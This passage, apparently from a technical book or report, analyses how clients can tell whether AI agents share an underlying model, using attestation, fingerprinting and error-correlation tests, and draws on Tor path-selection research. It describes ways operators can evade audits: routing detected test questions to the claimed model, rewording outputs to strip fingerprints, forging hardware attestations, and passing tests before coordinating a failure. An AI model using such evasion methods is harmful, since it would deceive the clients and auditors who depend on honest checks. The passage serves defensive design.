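MiniRep could limit the weight of copies because the experimenters gave it a list of which agents shared a model. An open directory has no such list. The agents' operators could supply one, but they may lose work if they truthfully disclose which model they use.

Suppose the importer wants two translators that run different models. Its agent picks two of the directory's eleven models at random, then one translator for each. Each of the forty copies is hired for about 0.45 per cent of jobs. An operator that falsely claims to run a twelfth model, which nobody else uses, is hired for about 17 per cent, 37 times as many. Bara points out that any system that gives extra influence to independent evidence creates this incentive. Agents gain by hiding what they have in common, and a coalition can try to create sources that look separate. Designing rules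 under which nobody profits from such lies is still an open problem.

Operators can also lie in the other direction, by advertising a well-known model and running a cheaper one.

### What agreement can't reveal

Operators might not disclose which agents are copies, and Bara proves that a client can't in general work it out from only the agents' answers and each agent's accuracy.

Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Two agents, each right 70 per cent of the time, both answer yes. If the second agent copied the first, its answer adds nothing, and the client's confidence in "yes" should be 0.700. If the agents err independently, Bayes' theorem gives

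0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

The client sees the same two answers in both cases, so a fixed rule must produce the same confidence in both. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.772, which is off by 0.072 either way. Any other figure is further off in one of the two cases. For agents with accuracy p, the unavoidable error is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

Choosing the confidence at random doesn't reduce the expected error below this limit.

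With only two reports, the error never exceeds about 0.075, but it grows with the number of reports. When ten such agents agree, the right confidence is 0.700 if nine of them copied the tenth and 0.9998 if all ten are independent. Using the same confidence for both cases therefore means being off by at least about 0.15 in one of them.

A long record of answers helps the client tell copies from independent agents. On questions with two possible answers, two independent agents with 70 per cent accuracy would agree 58 per cent of the time, while exact copies would always agree. But the client also needs some questions with known answers to estimate how accurate the agents are. Without them, it can't tell whether a pair that agrees 82 per cent of the time is two independent agents with 90 per cent accuracy or two agents with 70 per cent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.57.

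### Wording and sources in Bara's experiment

Similar wording might seem to be a clue that reports have a common source. Bara tested this with the same small language model and the same kind of company memos as in the earlier experiments. For each of 200 fictional companies, the model produced four reports, each with a revenue estimate and an explanation. Bara varied two things separately:

- the source, so that all four reports came from one memo or each came from its own;
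- the wording, so that the four explanations were similar or dissimilar.

In a pilot, asking the model to write in different styles had also changed how accurately it read the memos, so Bara left the estimates unchanged and had a program replace each explanation with text from a template.

A clustering method then estimated the number of sources. It converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped explanations whose numbers were close, and treated each group as one source. Changing the wording should not have affected the average count, but it changed it by 1.425. Raising the true number of sources from one to four should have raised the average count by 3, but it changed it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero.

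Adjusting how close two explanations had to be for the method to merge them didn't solve the problem. At a setting chosen to balance the different cases, the method wrongly merged 62 per cent of similarly worded pairs from different memos and wrongly separated 85 per cent of differently worded pairs from the same memo. At every setting, at least one of these error rates was 85 per cent or higher.

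This is strong evidence against one way of counting shared documents, but we can learn little from it about recognising shared weights. The same model wrote every report, so there were no differences in weights to detect. The templates were also artificial, and a model's own writing may contain traces of its identity that a template removes.

### Asking the operator

The easiest approach is to ask each operator which model its agent runs, including the exact version and any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The directory can then group agents whose operators give the same answer. ERC-8004's registration files could hold this information, but Xiong and colleagues describe them as the owners' own declarations.

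Operators may not know which model their agents run on. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. Of these 24 combinations, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and another three differed markedly from the official version. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

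The results also show how operators could share a model without knowing it. On two services, requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash both appeared to reach Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one operator bought the first and another bought the second, they could declare different models in good faith while running the same one. The test gives probabilities rather than proof, and the three services are not a sample of the whole market.

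Asking an agent which model it runs on is no better. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually named only their family and developer, and rarely gave correct technical details. An instruction telling three models that they were Meta's LLaMA made their answers much less reliable.

Declarations can still be useful if the client considers who gains from them. An operator that admits to running the directory's most common model gives up influence, unless the model's name attracts customers. Claiming to run a rare model brings an operator extra work, so a directory that can make only a limited number of checks should use most of them on those claims.

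### Statements signed by the model's host

Many operators rent their model from a company that hosts it. The host records which customers use which model, and often has less reason than they do to hide this. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way for hosts to sign their responses. The host computes a short code from the request and another from the complete response, then signs the two codes together. Changing either text would change its code, so anyone with both texts and the host's public key can check that they belong together. If the response names the model, the signature covers that name too.

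The signature doesn't prove that the name is correct. Guan states that the system can't establish which weights produced the response or whether the host is honest. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This objection is serious when the host might substitute a cheaper model, but weaker when the customer suspects a translator that rents the model from a reputable host.

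The importer has another problem because it deals with the translator, not the host. A translator could obtain a signed response from a rare model, discard it, and deliver a summary written by the common one. To prevent this, the signed response must be the summary itself, or the operator must supply a signed record of every later change. Guan's design allows such records, but they may reveal how the operator's service works. So far, Guan has tested the system only on a local prototype.

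### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and can sign a statement about what is running there. Two recent designs show how a host could use this to identify a model. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the weights stay secret but the server software is open source. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), further statements tie the model, the input and the prompt to a particular output.

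1. The server starts in the protected area, and the hardware records which software it is.
2. The server computes a digest of the weights, a short code that practically never comes out the same for two different files.
3. The hardware signs this information along with a random number from the client, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The client checks the signature and compares the digest with those of other agents.

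If two digests match, the agents run the same weights, and the client learns this without seeing the weights. The slowdown is modest. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model this way, it produced about 15 per cent less text per second when handling one request at a time and under 3 per cent less when handling 64 at once. But clients can use this method only if hosts offer it.

The protection also depends on who has physical control of the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys with equipment costing under $1,000 and used the keys to forge attestations.

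An operator can easily hide a copy from a client by changing one weight slightly, which produces a different digest and a model that makes practically the same mistakes. So although matching digests prove that two agents share a model, different digests are weak evidence that they don't.

Song replaces the hardware with a cryptographic proof. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, prompts and settings, and later proves that a response came from a computation consistent with them, without revealing them. The proof checks only a random sample of the computation, so by default a host could replace just under half of it and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, which is roughly 6.6 times the work. Even at the default, a proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Because the commitment also covers the prompts, two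 copies with different prompts would have different commitments, and a client could not tell from these that the weights are the same.

### Fingerprints in the output

When operators and hosts won't cooperate, a client can look for statistical traces of the model in an agent's answers. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) explains that LLMmap, the method Zhang and colleagues used on the resellers, sends a model eight questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six services they had set up themselves, three of which secretly ran the wrong model. It was right 96 per cent of the time. It raised false alarms in 3 per cent of tests on honest services and missed the wrong model in 5 per cent of tests on dishonest ones.

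An agent's prompt doesn't necessarily hide which model it runs on. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98 per cent accuracy in identifying the model behind a conversation.

A client can also compare two agents directly, without a list of known models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that sends both services the same 25 prompts about ten times each. If answers from different services match less closely than answers from the same service, the services are probably not running the same model in the same way. In 2024, this test found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models differed from the versions Meta had released. In trials with 13 models, it always detected when one model was substituted for another, except within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time.

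The test's sensitivity is a drawback for finding copies, because two translators with the same weights but different prompts may write differently enough to fail it, even if they misread the same clauses. The estimated distance between their outputs is more informative than a result of "different", since Gao and colleagues found that models from one family were usually close together.

Other methods check whether a service runs the model it claims. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the service's answers with those of a genuine copy that the auditor runs, and avoids question patterns that would reveal the audit. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) addresses services that substitute another model for only some answers. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for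 differences that affect the whole batch, such as the service's settings, and counts the answers that still look out of place.

On 26 honest services, *API-TAIL* raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers to 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected no substitutions in the settings where they could be compared. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* detected it only 7 per cent of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers.

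*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check closed models such as GPT or Claude. *KBF* (2026) needs only access to the official service. It uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in which ones they answer correctly. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models.

An operator that expects an audit can still evade it. Cai and colleagues point out that a service can recognise test questions and send only those to the claimed model. An operator could also have a second model reword every answer. This might remove the fingerprint without correcting the first model's mistakes, such as a misread clause in a summary.

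Even rare mistakes matter if clients seek out unusual models. Suppose fingerprinting mislabels one copy in twenty as some other model. Two of the forty translators that share a model will then be grouped with the ten that really are different. A client who picks one of those twelve at random for a second opinion will get a mislabelled copy one time in six.

### Comparing errors on probe questions

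A client can avoid the question of identity by measuring what it ultimately cares about, whether two agents make the same mistakes. It gives both agents the same probe questions, for which it already has reliable answers, and records which ones each gets wrong. If the agents are wrong on fractions q₁ and q₂ of the questions, and both are wrong on a fraction b, their error correlation is

ρ = (b − q₁q₂) / √[q₁(1 − q₁) q₂(1 − q₂)]

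The questions must be hard enough that the agents make some errors. The table shows what a client could expect from 200 questions if both agents have the same error rate. The correlations used are close to those measured for different models and for copies of the same model.

| Each agent's error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.4 | 21 | 38 |
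| 20% | 0.7 | 30 | 19 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 2% | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

At a 20 per cent error rate, the difference is usually large enough to see. At 2 per cent, luck could easily hide it.

Small samples have already caused problems. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested whether models from different companies chose the same wrong option more often than chance. It calculated chance by shuffling each model's wrong answers, which accounts for habits such as favouring option B. One comparison had only 46 shared questions, only 12 of which both models got wrong, too few for a statistically significant result.

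The method can separate copies from other models when there are enough errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. But errors were not measurably more alike between models of the same family than between other models. Kim and colleagues found in one data set that two models' agreement on wrong answers was only about two percentage points higher if they came from the same company, after allowing for accuracy. Overlapping errors are therefore poor evidence that models belong to the same family, though a client choosing a second opinion may not need to know the family.

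Mistakes in the answer key can inflate the overlap. Probe questions lose their value if operators learn them, and like other test jobs, they can easily miss a rare clause. An operator could also add random errors to make its agent look independent, but this would make the agent less accurate.

### Descendants, switches and shared training data

A fine-tuned model has a different digest from its parent, and its outputs can differ noticeably after very little training. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, their test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data. The model may still have had its parent's weaknesses. Some fine-tuned models consist of an unchanged base model and a small set of added weights, as in *Trusted Model Environment*. A host could attest to the base model's digest separately, which would reveal the common ancestor.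 The client would still need probe questions to find out how many errors the descendants share.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that agents can also change models without changing their names. Zhang and colleagues warn that a service that passes a test today may use a different model tomorrow. Some services choose a model separately for each request, and *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that evidence about a model's family or version doesn't establish which model handled a particular request. For example, two translators that normally run different models might both switch to the same backup model during an outage. An earlier fingerprint wouldn't reveal this, so a client that needs independent opinions on an important contract needs evidence about that specific job, which a signed or attested response can provide.

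Models with no common ancestor can still learn the same mistakes from similar training data. Gorbett and colleagues made 498 comparisons between pairs of models on particular data sets. The models' errors were positively correlated in every comparison with one type of classifier and in 89 per cent of those with another. Bara notes that two sources with separate histories may still have a common cause that nobody recorded, so records of where each model came from can't rule out shared mistakes.

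## Choosing intermediaries that do not fail together

Information about which agents share a model, a host or an owner is useful only if it changes which agents a client hires together. Tor software makes a similar choice for every connection. It sends traffic through three relays (a guard, a middle relay and an exit), which forward it immediately instead of shuffling it as mixes do. Anyone who can watch both ends of this path can therefore match the traffic by timing and volume and work out who is visiting which site. Watching one end isn't enough for this attack, so a user's safety from it depends on whether the two ends can fail together.

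### Relay families and address blocks

Tor's basic defence is two rules from the Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*. A client doesn't use two relays from the same family, or from the same block of internet addresses, in one path. A family is a set of relays that declare a common operator. A block is the set of addresses that share their first 16 bits in IPv4, or their first 32 in IPv6. Neighbouring addresses often belong to one hosting company, so the block rule catches some undeclared links between relays.

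The family rule relies on operators to say which relays they run. Since 2004, two relays have counted as one family only if each lists the other. *Happy Families* (nickm, 2025), a post on the Tor Project's blog, explains why a listing by only one of them is not enough. An attacker could set up a relay that lists as family every relay the attacker doesn't run. Clients that used it would then avoid the honest relays and complete their paths with the attacker's other ones.

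Mutual lists grow quickly. A family of 100 relays needs 9,900 entries, and by 2025 such lists filled about 85 per cent of the space in the relay descriptions that clients download. *Upcoming Stabilization of Tor 0.4.9.x* (Alex) reports that some large operators had to split their relays into several lists to stay under a size limit. In the new system, each relay instead carries a certificate signed with the family's secret key. The first stable version with this system came out on 12 February 2026, according to the release notes for Tor 0.4.9.5 (David, 2026). Older clients still need the lists, and *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* (ahf, 2026) gave 1 September 2026 as the target date for cutting those clients off.

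Neither system restrains a dishonest operator, who can declare no family and rent addresses in different blocks. In February 2016, Winter and colleagues counted about 400 families among 7,000 relays, and noted that honest operators sometimes forget to declare theirs. Tor's directory authorities, the servers that publish the list of relays, also limit how many relays can share one address, but that limit has risen from two to four and then to eight, according to hiro (2026), in *support policy vs. actual expectations beyond the end-of-life date*.

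Perry (2025) points out in *Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti* that the rules can even help an attacker. If a user's guard belongs to a family that also runs 5 per cent of Tor's exit capacity, the user's software will never choose those exits. Someone with an unrelated guard would avoid them for 100 connections in a row only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so whoever runs a website where the user regularly logs in can infer which family the guard belongs to, and therefore which relays to watch.

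Perry's proposal, which is still open, would let clients choose the guard and the exit without regard to family or address block. The rules would apply only to the middle relay, to stop one family from supplying the whole path. This would still protect users from an honest operator whose records leak. Perry accepts more risk from shared ownership at the two ends because he thinks attackers ignore the rules.

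Relays can also share a weakness that neither rule covers. Wang and Cho (2026), in *Who Carries Tor?*, warn that a few large networks may be able to see a substantial fraction of the traffic entering and leaving Tor. Two relays with different owners and distant addresses may depend on the same large network.

### Trust-Aware Path Selection

*Avoiding The Man on the Wire* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) replaced yes-or-no rules with probabilities. Its method, Trust-Aware Path Selection, starts from a user's beliefs about where an adversary might be watching, expressed as a probability distribution over sets of places. Jaggard, Johnson and colleagues (2014) had developed this approach in *Representing Network Trust and Using It to Improve Anonymous Communication*. A distribution over sets can include common causes. For example, an adversary may be able to watch two networks at once because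 one company owns both or one government has power over both.

Johnson and colleagues tested two sets of beliefs. "The Man" is a single powerful adversary in an unknown position. It has a 10 per cent chance of controlling each organisation that runs networks or the exchange points where networks connect. Its chance of controlling each relay family is between 2 and 10 per cent, and is lowest for long-running families. In "Countries", every country is a separate adversary that can watch everything within its borders.

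A small calculation shows why common causes matter. Suppose two organisations carry traffic between a user and the guard, and two others carry it between the exit and a website. Leaving aside the relays themselves, The Man can watch both ends with probability

(1 − 0.9²)² ≈ 0.036

Now suppose that one organisation is on both sides, along with one other organisation on each side. The probability becomes

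0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109

Each organisation is as trustworthy as before, but the risk has tripled.

The method works as follows when all Tor users adopt it.

1. Whoever publishes the beliefs sorts the internet's networks into groups, 200 for users and 200 for destinations in the simulations. Each group has one representative network. The software treats every member of the group as if it were the representative, so its choices reveal only the group.
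2. The client scores each possible guard. With a single adversary, the score is the probability that nobody is watching the route to this guard or to any guard the client already has.
3. It draws a guard at random from those with scores close to the best, favouring relays with more bandwidth. It repeats this until it has enough guards.
4. For each new path, it picks one of its guards at random. It then scores every exit by the probability that no adversary can watch both ends.
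5. It puts the safest exits in a pool and adds riskier ones, in order of score, until the pool has enough bandwidth. It draws the exit from this pool.
6. It chooses the middle relay in Tor's usual way.

In the main simulations, if the best exit carried a 1 per cent risk, all exits with a risk of up to 2 per cent went into the pool. Exits with a risk of up to 10 per cent could join until the pool held a fifth of all exit bandwidth. As with the pool rule for remailers, a larger pool spreads the load but includes less trustworthy relays.

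A second version is for a minority of users who want to blend in with everyone else. They choose guards from the most trusted 0.5 per cent of guard bandwidth. They can choose exits as ordinary users do, or as strictly as they choose guards.

Johnson and colleagues simulated a web user and a chat user on a popular American network during one week in December 2013. The web user made varied connections, and the chat user connected repeatedly to one server.

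| Who uses the method, and how | Measure | Ordinary Tor | Trust-aware |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone; web use, against The Man | Chance of at least one successful attack | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Everyone; web use, against Countries | Median share of connections exposed to a country unnecessarily | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| A minority; chat, against The Man, ordinary exits | Chance of at least one successful attack | 0.68 | 0.2 |
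| A minority; chat, against The Man, strict exits | Chance of at least one successful attack | 0.68 | 0.1 |

If the user and the website are both in the country that can watch the connection, no choice of relays can prevent the exposure. Any other exposure is unnecessary.

The extra safety makes Tor slower. In a separate simulation of the minority version, the median time to download a small file rose from 2.2 seconds to 2.7 seconds with ordinary exits and to 3.8 seconds with strict ones.

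These results assume that the user's beliefs about the adversary are right. To see what happens when they are wrong, Johnson and colleagues kept those beliefs fixed and changed the real adversary in eight ways. In seven of them, the web user's risk stayed between 0.40 and 0.49, including one in which the adversary was a quarter more likely to control each organisation and relay family. In the eighth, the adversary compromised each relay and each connection independently, regardless of who owned them, and the risk rose to 0.68. A typical connection was about as likely to be compromised as before, but the user was mainly wrong about which risks went together, so the method was avoiding shared risks that no longer existed.

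### How a careful choice can backfire

If only one user trusts a relay, anyone who sees traffic leave that relay can guess whose it is. *Trust-based Anonymous Communication* (Johnson, Syverson and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with five highly trusted relays, 1,000 ordinary ones and ten that are probably compromised. The adversary watches the destination and knows which relays the user trusts. There are 1,000 other users, who choose relays at random. If the user picks only trusted relays, the adversary assigns the right user a probability of 25 per cent on average. Picking at random lowers this to 11 per cent.

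The 2011 paper proposes choosing the first relay from the trusted five, the next from a larger pool and the last from the whole network. This "downhill" path lowers the figure to 2.7 per cent. The first relay, which could identify the user directly, is then one of the safest, and the choice of last relay, next to the destination, reveals little about who chose it. The benefit depends on good information about the most trusted relays. If the user is wrong about enough of them, choosing at random would be safer.

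Repeated choices reveal more about the user's location. Astoria, an earlier method, chose guards and exits based on the user's exact location and destination, to keep the same network from appearing at both ends. In the 2015 study, Johnson and colleagues simulated an attacker with a few relays and many web servers, which could make a visitor's browser connect to one server after another. After 300 destinations, the attacker had seen all three of the user's guards 94 per cent of the time. After 1,000, in the cases where it had seen all the guards, it could on average narrow the user's network from 389 possibilities to the equivalent of fewer than six equally likely ones.

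Trust-Aware Path Selection groups locations to prevent this, but *Tempest* (Wails, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that internet routes change often enough to weaken the protection. Each route change gives a malicious website a new list of networks the user might be on, and the website can rule out any network that is missing from any of the lists.

If a selection method is predictable, attackers can also position themselves to be chosen. *Guard Placement Attacks on Path Selection Algorithms for Tor* (Wan, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) shows that attackers can place relays where a location-based method is most likely to choose them. A relay in a rare and apparently safe location can attract far more users than its cost would suggest.

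Exposure matters less to most clients of AI agents than to Tor users. For example, a translator that receives the importer's contract can already read the importer's name in it. But placement attacks carry over directly. Instead of running a well-placed relay, the attacker falsely claims that its agent runs a rare model.

### Models, hosts, data sources and operators

*Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) argues that trust can protect Tor users in practice only if it covers every part of the route, including exchange points and undersea cables. An agent also depends on several things that can fail, and other agents may depend on the same ones. In place of network locations, a client can consider

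- the model, which may misread the document;
- the host that runs the model, which may have a fault or substitute another model;
- the data source, such as a legal dictionary with a wrong entry;
- the operator, who may write a bad prompt or cheat.

Suppose that on any job there is a 5 per cent chance that a translator's model causes an error, 1 per cent that its host does, 2 per cent that its data source does and 2 per cent that its operator does. If these causes are independent, each translator is wrong on 9.7 per cent of jobs. When two translators share a cause, it affects both at once. If s is the chance that a shared cause strikes and r is the chance that at least one of a translator's unshared causes does, both translators are wrong with probability

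s + (1 − s)r²

| What the two translators share | Both wrong |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 0.9% |
| Host | 1.8% |
| Data source | 2.6% |
| Model | 5.2% |
| Model and host | 6.1% |

The error rates in the table are assumptions, but they show why using a different model isn't always enough. Two translators that use different models but the same faulty dictionary are nearly three times as likely to fail together as two that share nothing. Running translators on separate hosts hardly helps if they use the same model.

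### A second copy or a weaker stranger

Sharing a model can be acceptable if the alternative is much less accurate. Suppose agents A1 and A2 are copies that are each wrong on 5 per cent of jobs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Agent B runs a different model and is wrong on 10 per cent of jobs. The earlier formula for error correlation, rearranged, gives the chance that two agents with error rates q₁ and q₂ both fail:

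q₁q₂ + ρ√[q₁(1 − q₁) q₂(1 − q₂)]

For the two copies, this is 0.05² + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.05 per cent. The table compares them with the pair A1 and B, first assuming that B errs independently of A1 and then assuming that their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about what Chen and Kohli measured between different models.

| | A1 and A2 | A1 and B, independent | A1 and B, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
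| As backups, both fail | 4.05% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| As a two-step chain, both succeed | 94.1% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Exactly one is wrong | 1.9% | 14% | 8.8% |

B makes twice as many mistakes as A2, but if its mistakes are independent of A1's, replacing A2 with B as the backup cuts joint failures to about an eighth. In a chain, the same replacement raises the failure rate from about 6 to 14.5 per cent. The best partner for A1 therefore depends on whether the client wants a backup or a chain.

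B's advantage as a backup depends heavily on its independence and also on its accuracy. At a correlation of 0.4, B is only slightly better than A2, the second copy, and above about 0.54 it is worse. If the correlation stays at 0.4 but B is wrong on more than about 16 per cent of jobs, A2 is again the better backup. Gradient Institute acknowledges that diversity may reduce consistency or efficiency and, judging by these figures, its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits.

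To catch the first translator's errors, the importer could send every contract to two translators and pay a lawyer to settle any disagreement. In the worst case, two wrong summaries always match, so the lawyer sees only the contracts on which exactly one translator is wrong. With A1 and A2, the lawyer reviews 1.9 per cent of contracts, and 4.05 per cent contain an unnoticed error. Replacing A2 with an independent B adds about 12 reviews per 100 contracts and catches about 3.6 more errors, which is worthwhile if an unnoticed error costs more than about 3.4 reviews. At a correlation of 0.4, an unnoticed error would have to cost more than about seven reviews.

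Shared mistakes do more harm under majority voting. If the importer adds an independent B to A1 and A2, the majority is wrong on 4.2 per cent of jobs, because the two copies outvote B whenever they share a mistake. Three copies are wrong about as often, on 4.1 per cent of jobs in the common-outcome model. Replacing A2 with another independent agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time lowers the majority's error rate to 1.9 per cent.

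Three different models help less when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.4 between every pair and all three are equally accurate, the same statistical model predicts that they will beat the three copies only when each is wrong on less than about 7.8 per cent of jobs.

### Random choice, caps and joint estimates

A client choosing from a whole directory could hire agents at random, cap the number from each model lineage, or estimate how often each possible set of agents fails together. The importer's fifty translators illustrate all three methods. Suppose the forty copies have the same error rate and correlation as A1 and A2, and the other ten translators run ten different models and are each wrong on 10 per cent of jobs. The errors of any two translators with different models have a correlation of 0.4, except for those of one translator, Z, which have a correlation of only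 0.1 with anyone else's.

| How the importer picks two translators | What it must know | Both wrong |
|---|---|---:|
| At random | Nothing | 3.7% |
| Two models at random, then one translator for each | Lineages | 3.9% |
| One copy and one of the other ten at random | Lineages and accuracy | 2.9% |
| The pair least likely to fail together: Z and a copy | Joint failure rates | 1.2% |

A cap of one translator per lineage does slightly worse than random choice here, because it usually picks two of the weaker models. It works much better when models are equally good. If all fifty translators were wrong on 5 per cent of jobs, and errors had a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of different models, the cap would lower the joint failure rate from 3.4 to about 2.2 per cent. Accuracy should therefore be checked before a cap is applied.

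Joint estimation gives the best result in the table, but it needs a lot of evidence. Suppose there is no translator like Z, and each of the ten alternatives fails together with a copy on 3.1 per cent of jobs. On 200 test contracts, the importer would expect about six joint failures for each alternative. The best of the ten will typically have only about three by luck, so the importer should test the chosen pair again on fresh contracts.

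While evidence is scarce, the importer can use lineage to estimate the correlation between two intermediaries' failures, as it can to estimate a newcomer's accuracy. It could start by assuming a correlation of 0.8 for two copies of the same model and 0.4 for two different models, then adjust each figure as test results come in.

Caps also reward operators that falsely claim to run a rare model. The earlier example had one invented model, but an attacker can invent many. Suppose an attacker adds ten translators to the directory, bringing the total to sixty. All ten run the common model, but the attacker claims that each runs a different new one. If the importer picks two translators at random, it will hire at least one of the attacker's on 31 per cent of jobs. If it picks two apparent models at random and then one translator for each, the figure rises to 74 per cent.

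The directory can remove this incentive by grouping all agents without good evidence of their lineage and counting the group as one model. The attacker's ten translators would then share one place among twelve, and the importer would hire one of them on about 17 per cent of jobs. But an honest newcomer with an unusual model would also have to share that place until it could prove what it runs.

An operator can also benefit from falsely claiming to run somebody else's model. If nine false entries claimed to run the same model as Z, a client that wanted that model would reach Z only one time in ten. Tor blocks a similar trick by treating two relays as a family only if both declare it. A certificate from the model's developer or host could provide the same protection for agents, although the Tor Project warns relay operators that anyone with a leaked family key can falsely claim to be a member.

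Renaming a copy is less likely to fool joint estimates, because the copy keeps making the same mistakes. But joint estimates offer little protection against a planned failure. An operator could run two different models under unrelated names, have both translate the test contracts honestly, and then make both misstate the same clause in a contract that matters. A client therefore still needs a limit per operator, even if it has excellent data on errors. A 1 per cent chance that a copy and Z share a dishonest owner who will cheat on this job raises the risk that both summaries are wrong from 1.2 to 2.1 per cent.

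Always hiring the best pair would also make Z an obvious target, since whoever bought or hijacked it would handle all the importer's contracts. Trust-Aware Path Selection limits this danger by choosing at random among relays with similar scores. But every pair in the importer's directory with a joint failure rate below 3 per cent includes Z. To use Z for only half its contracts, the importer would have to give the other half to pairs that fail together 3.1 per cent of the time.
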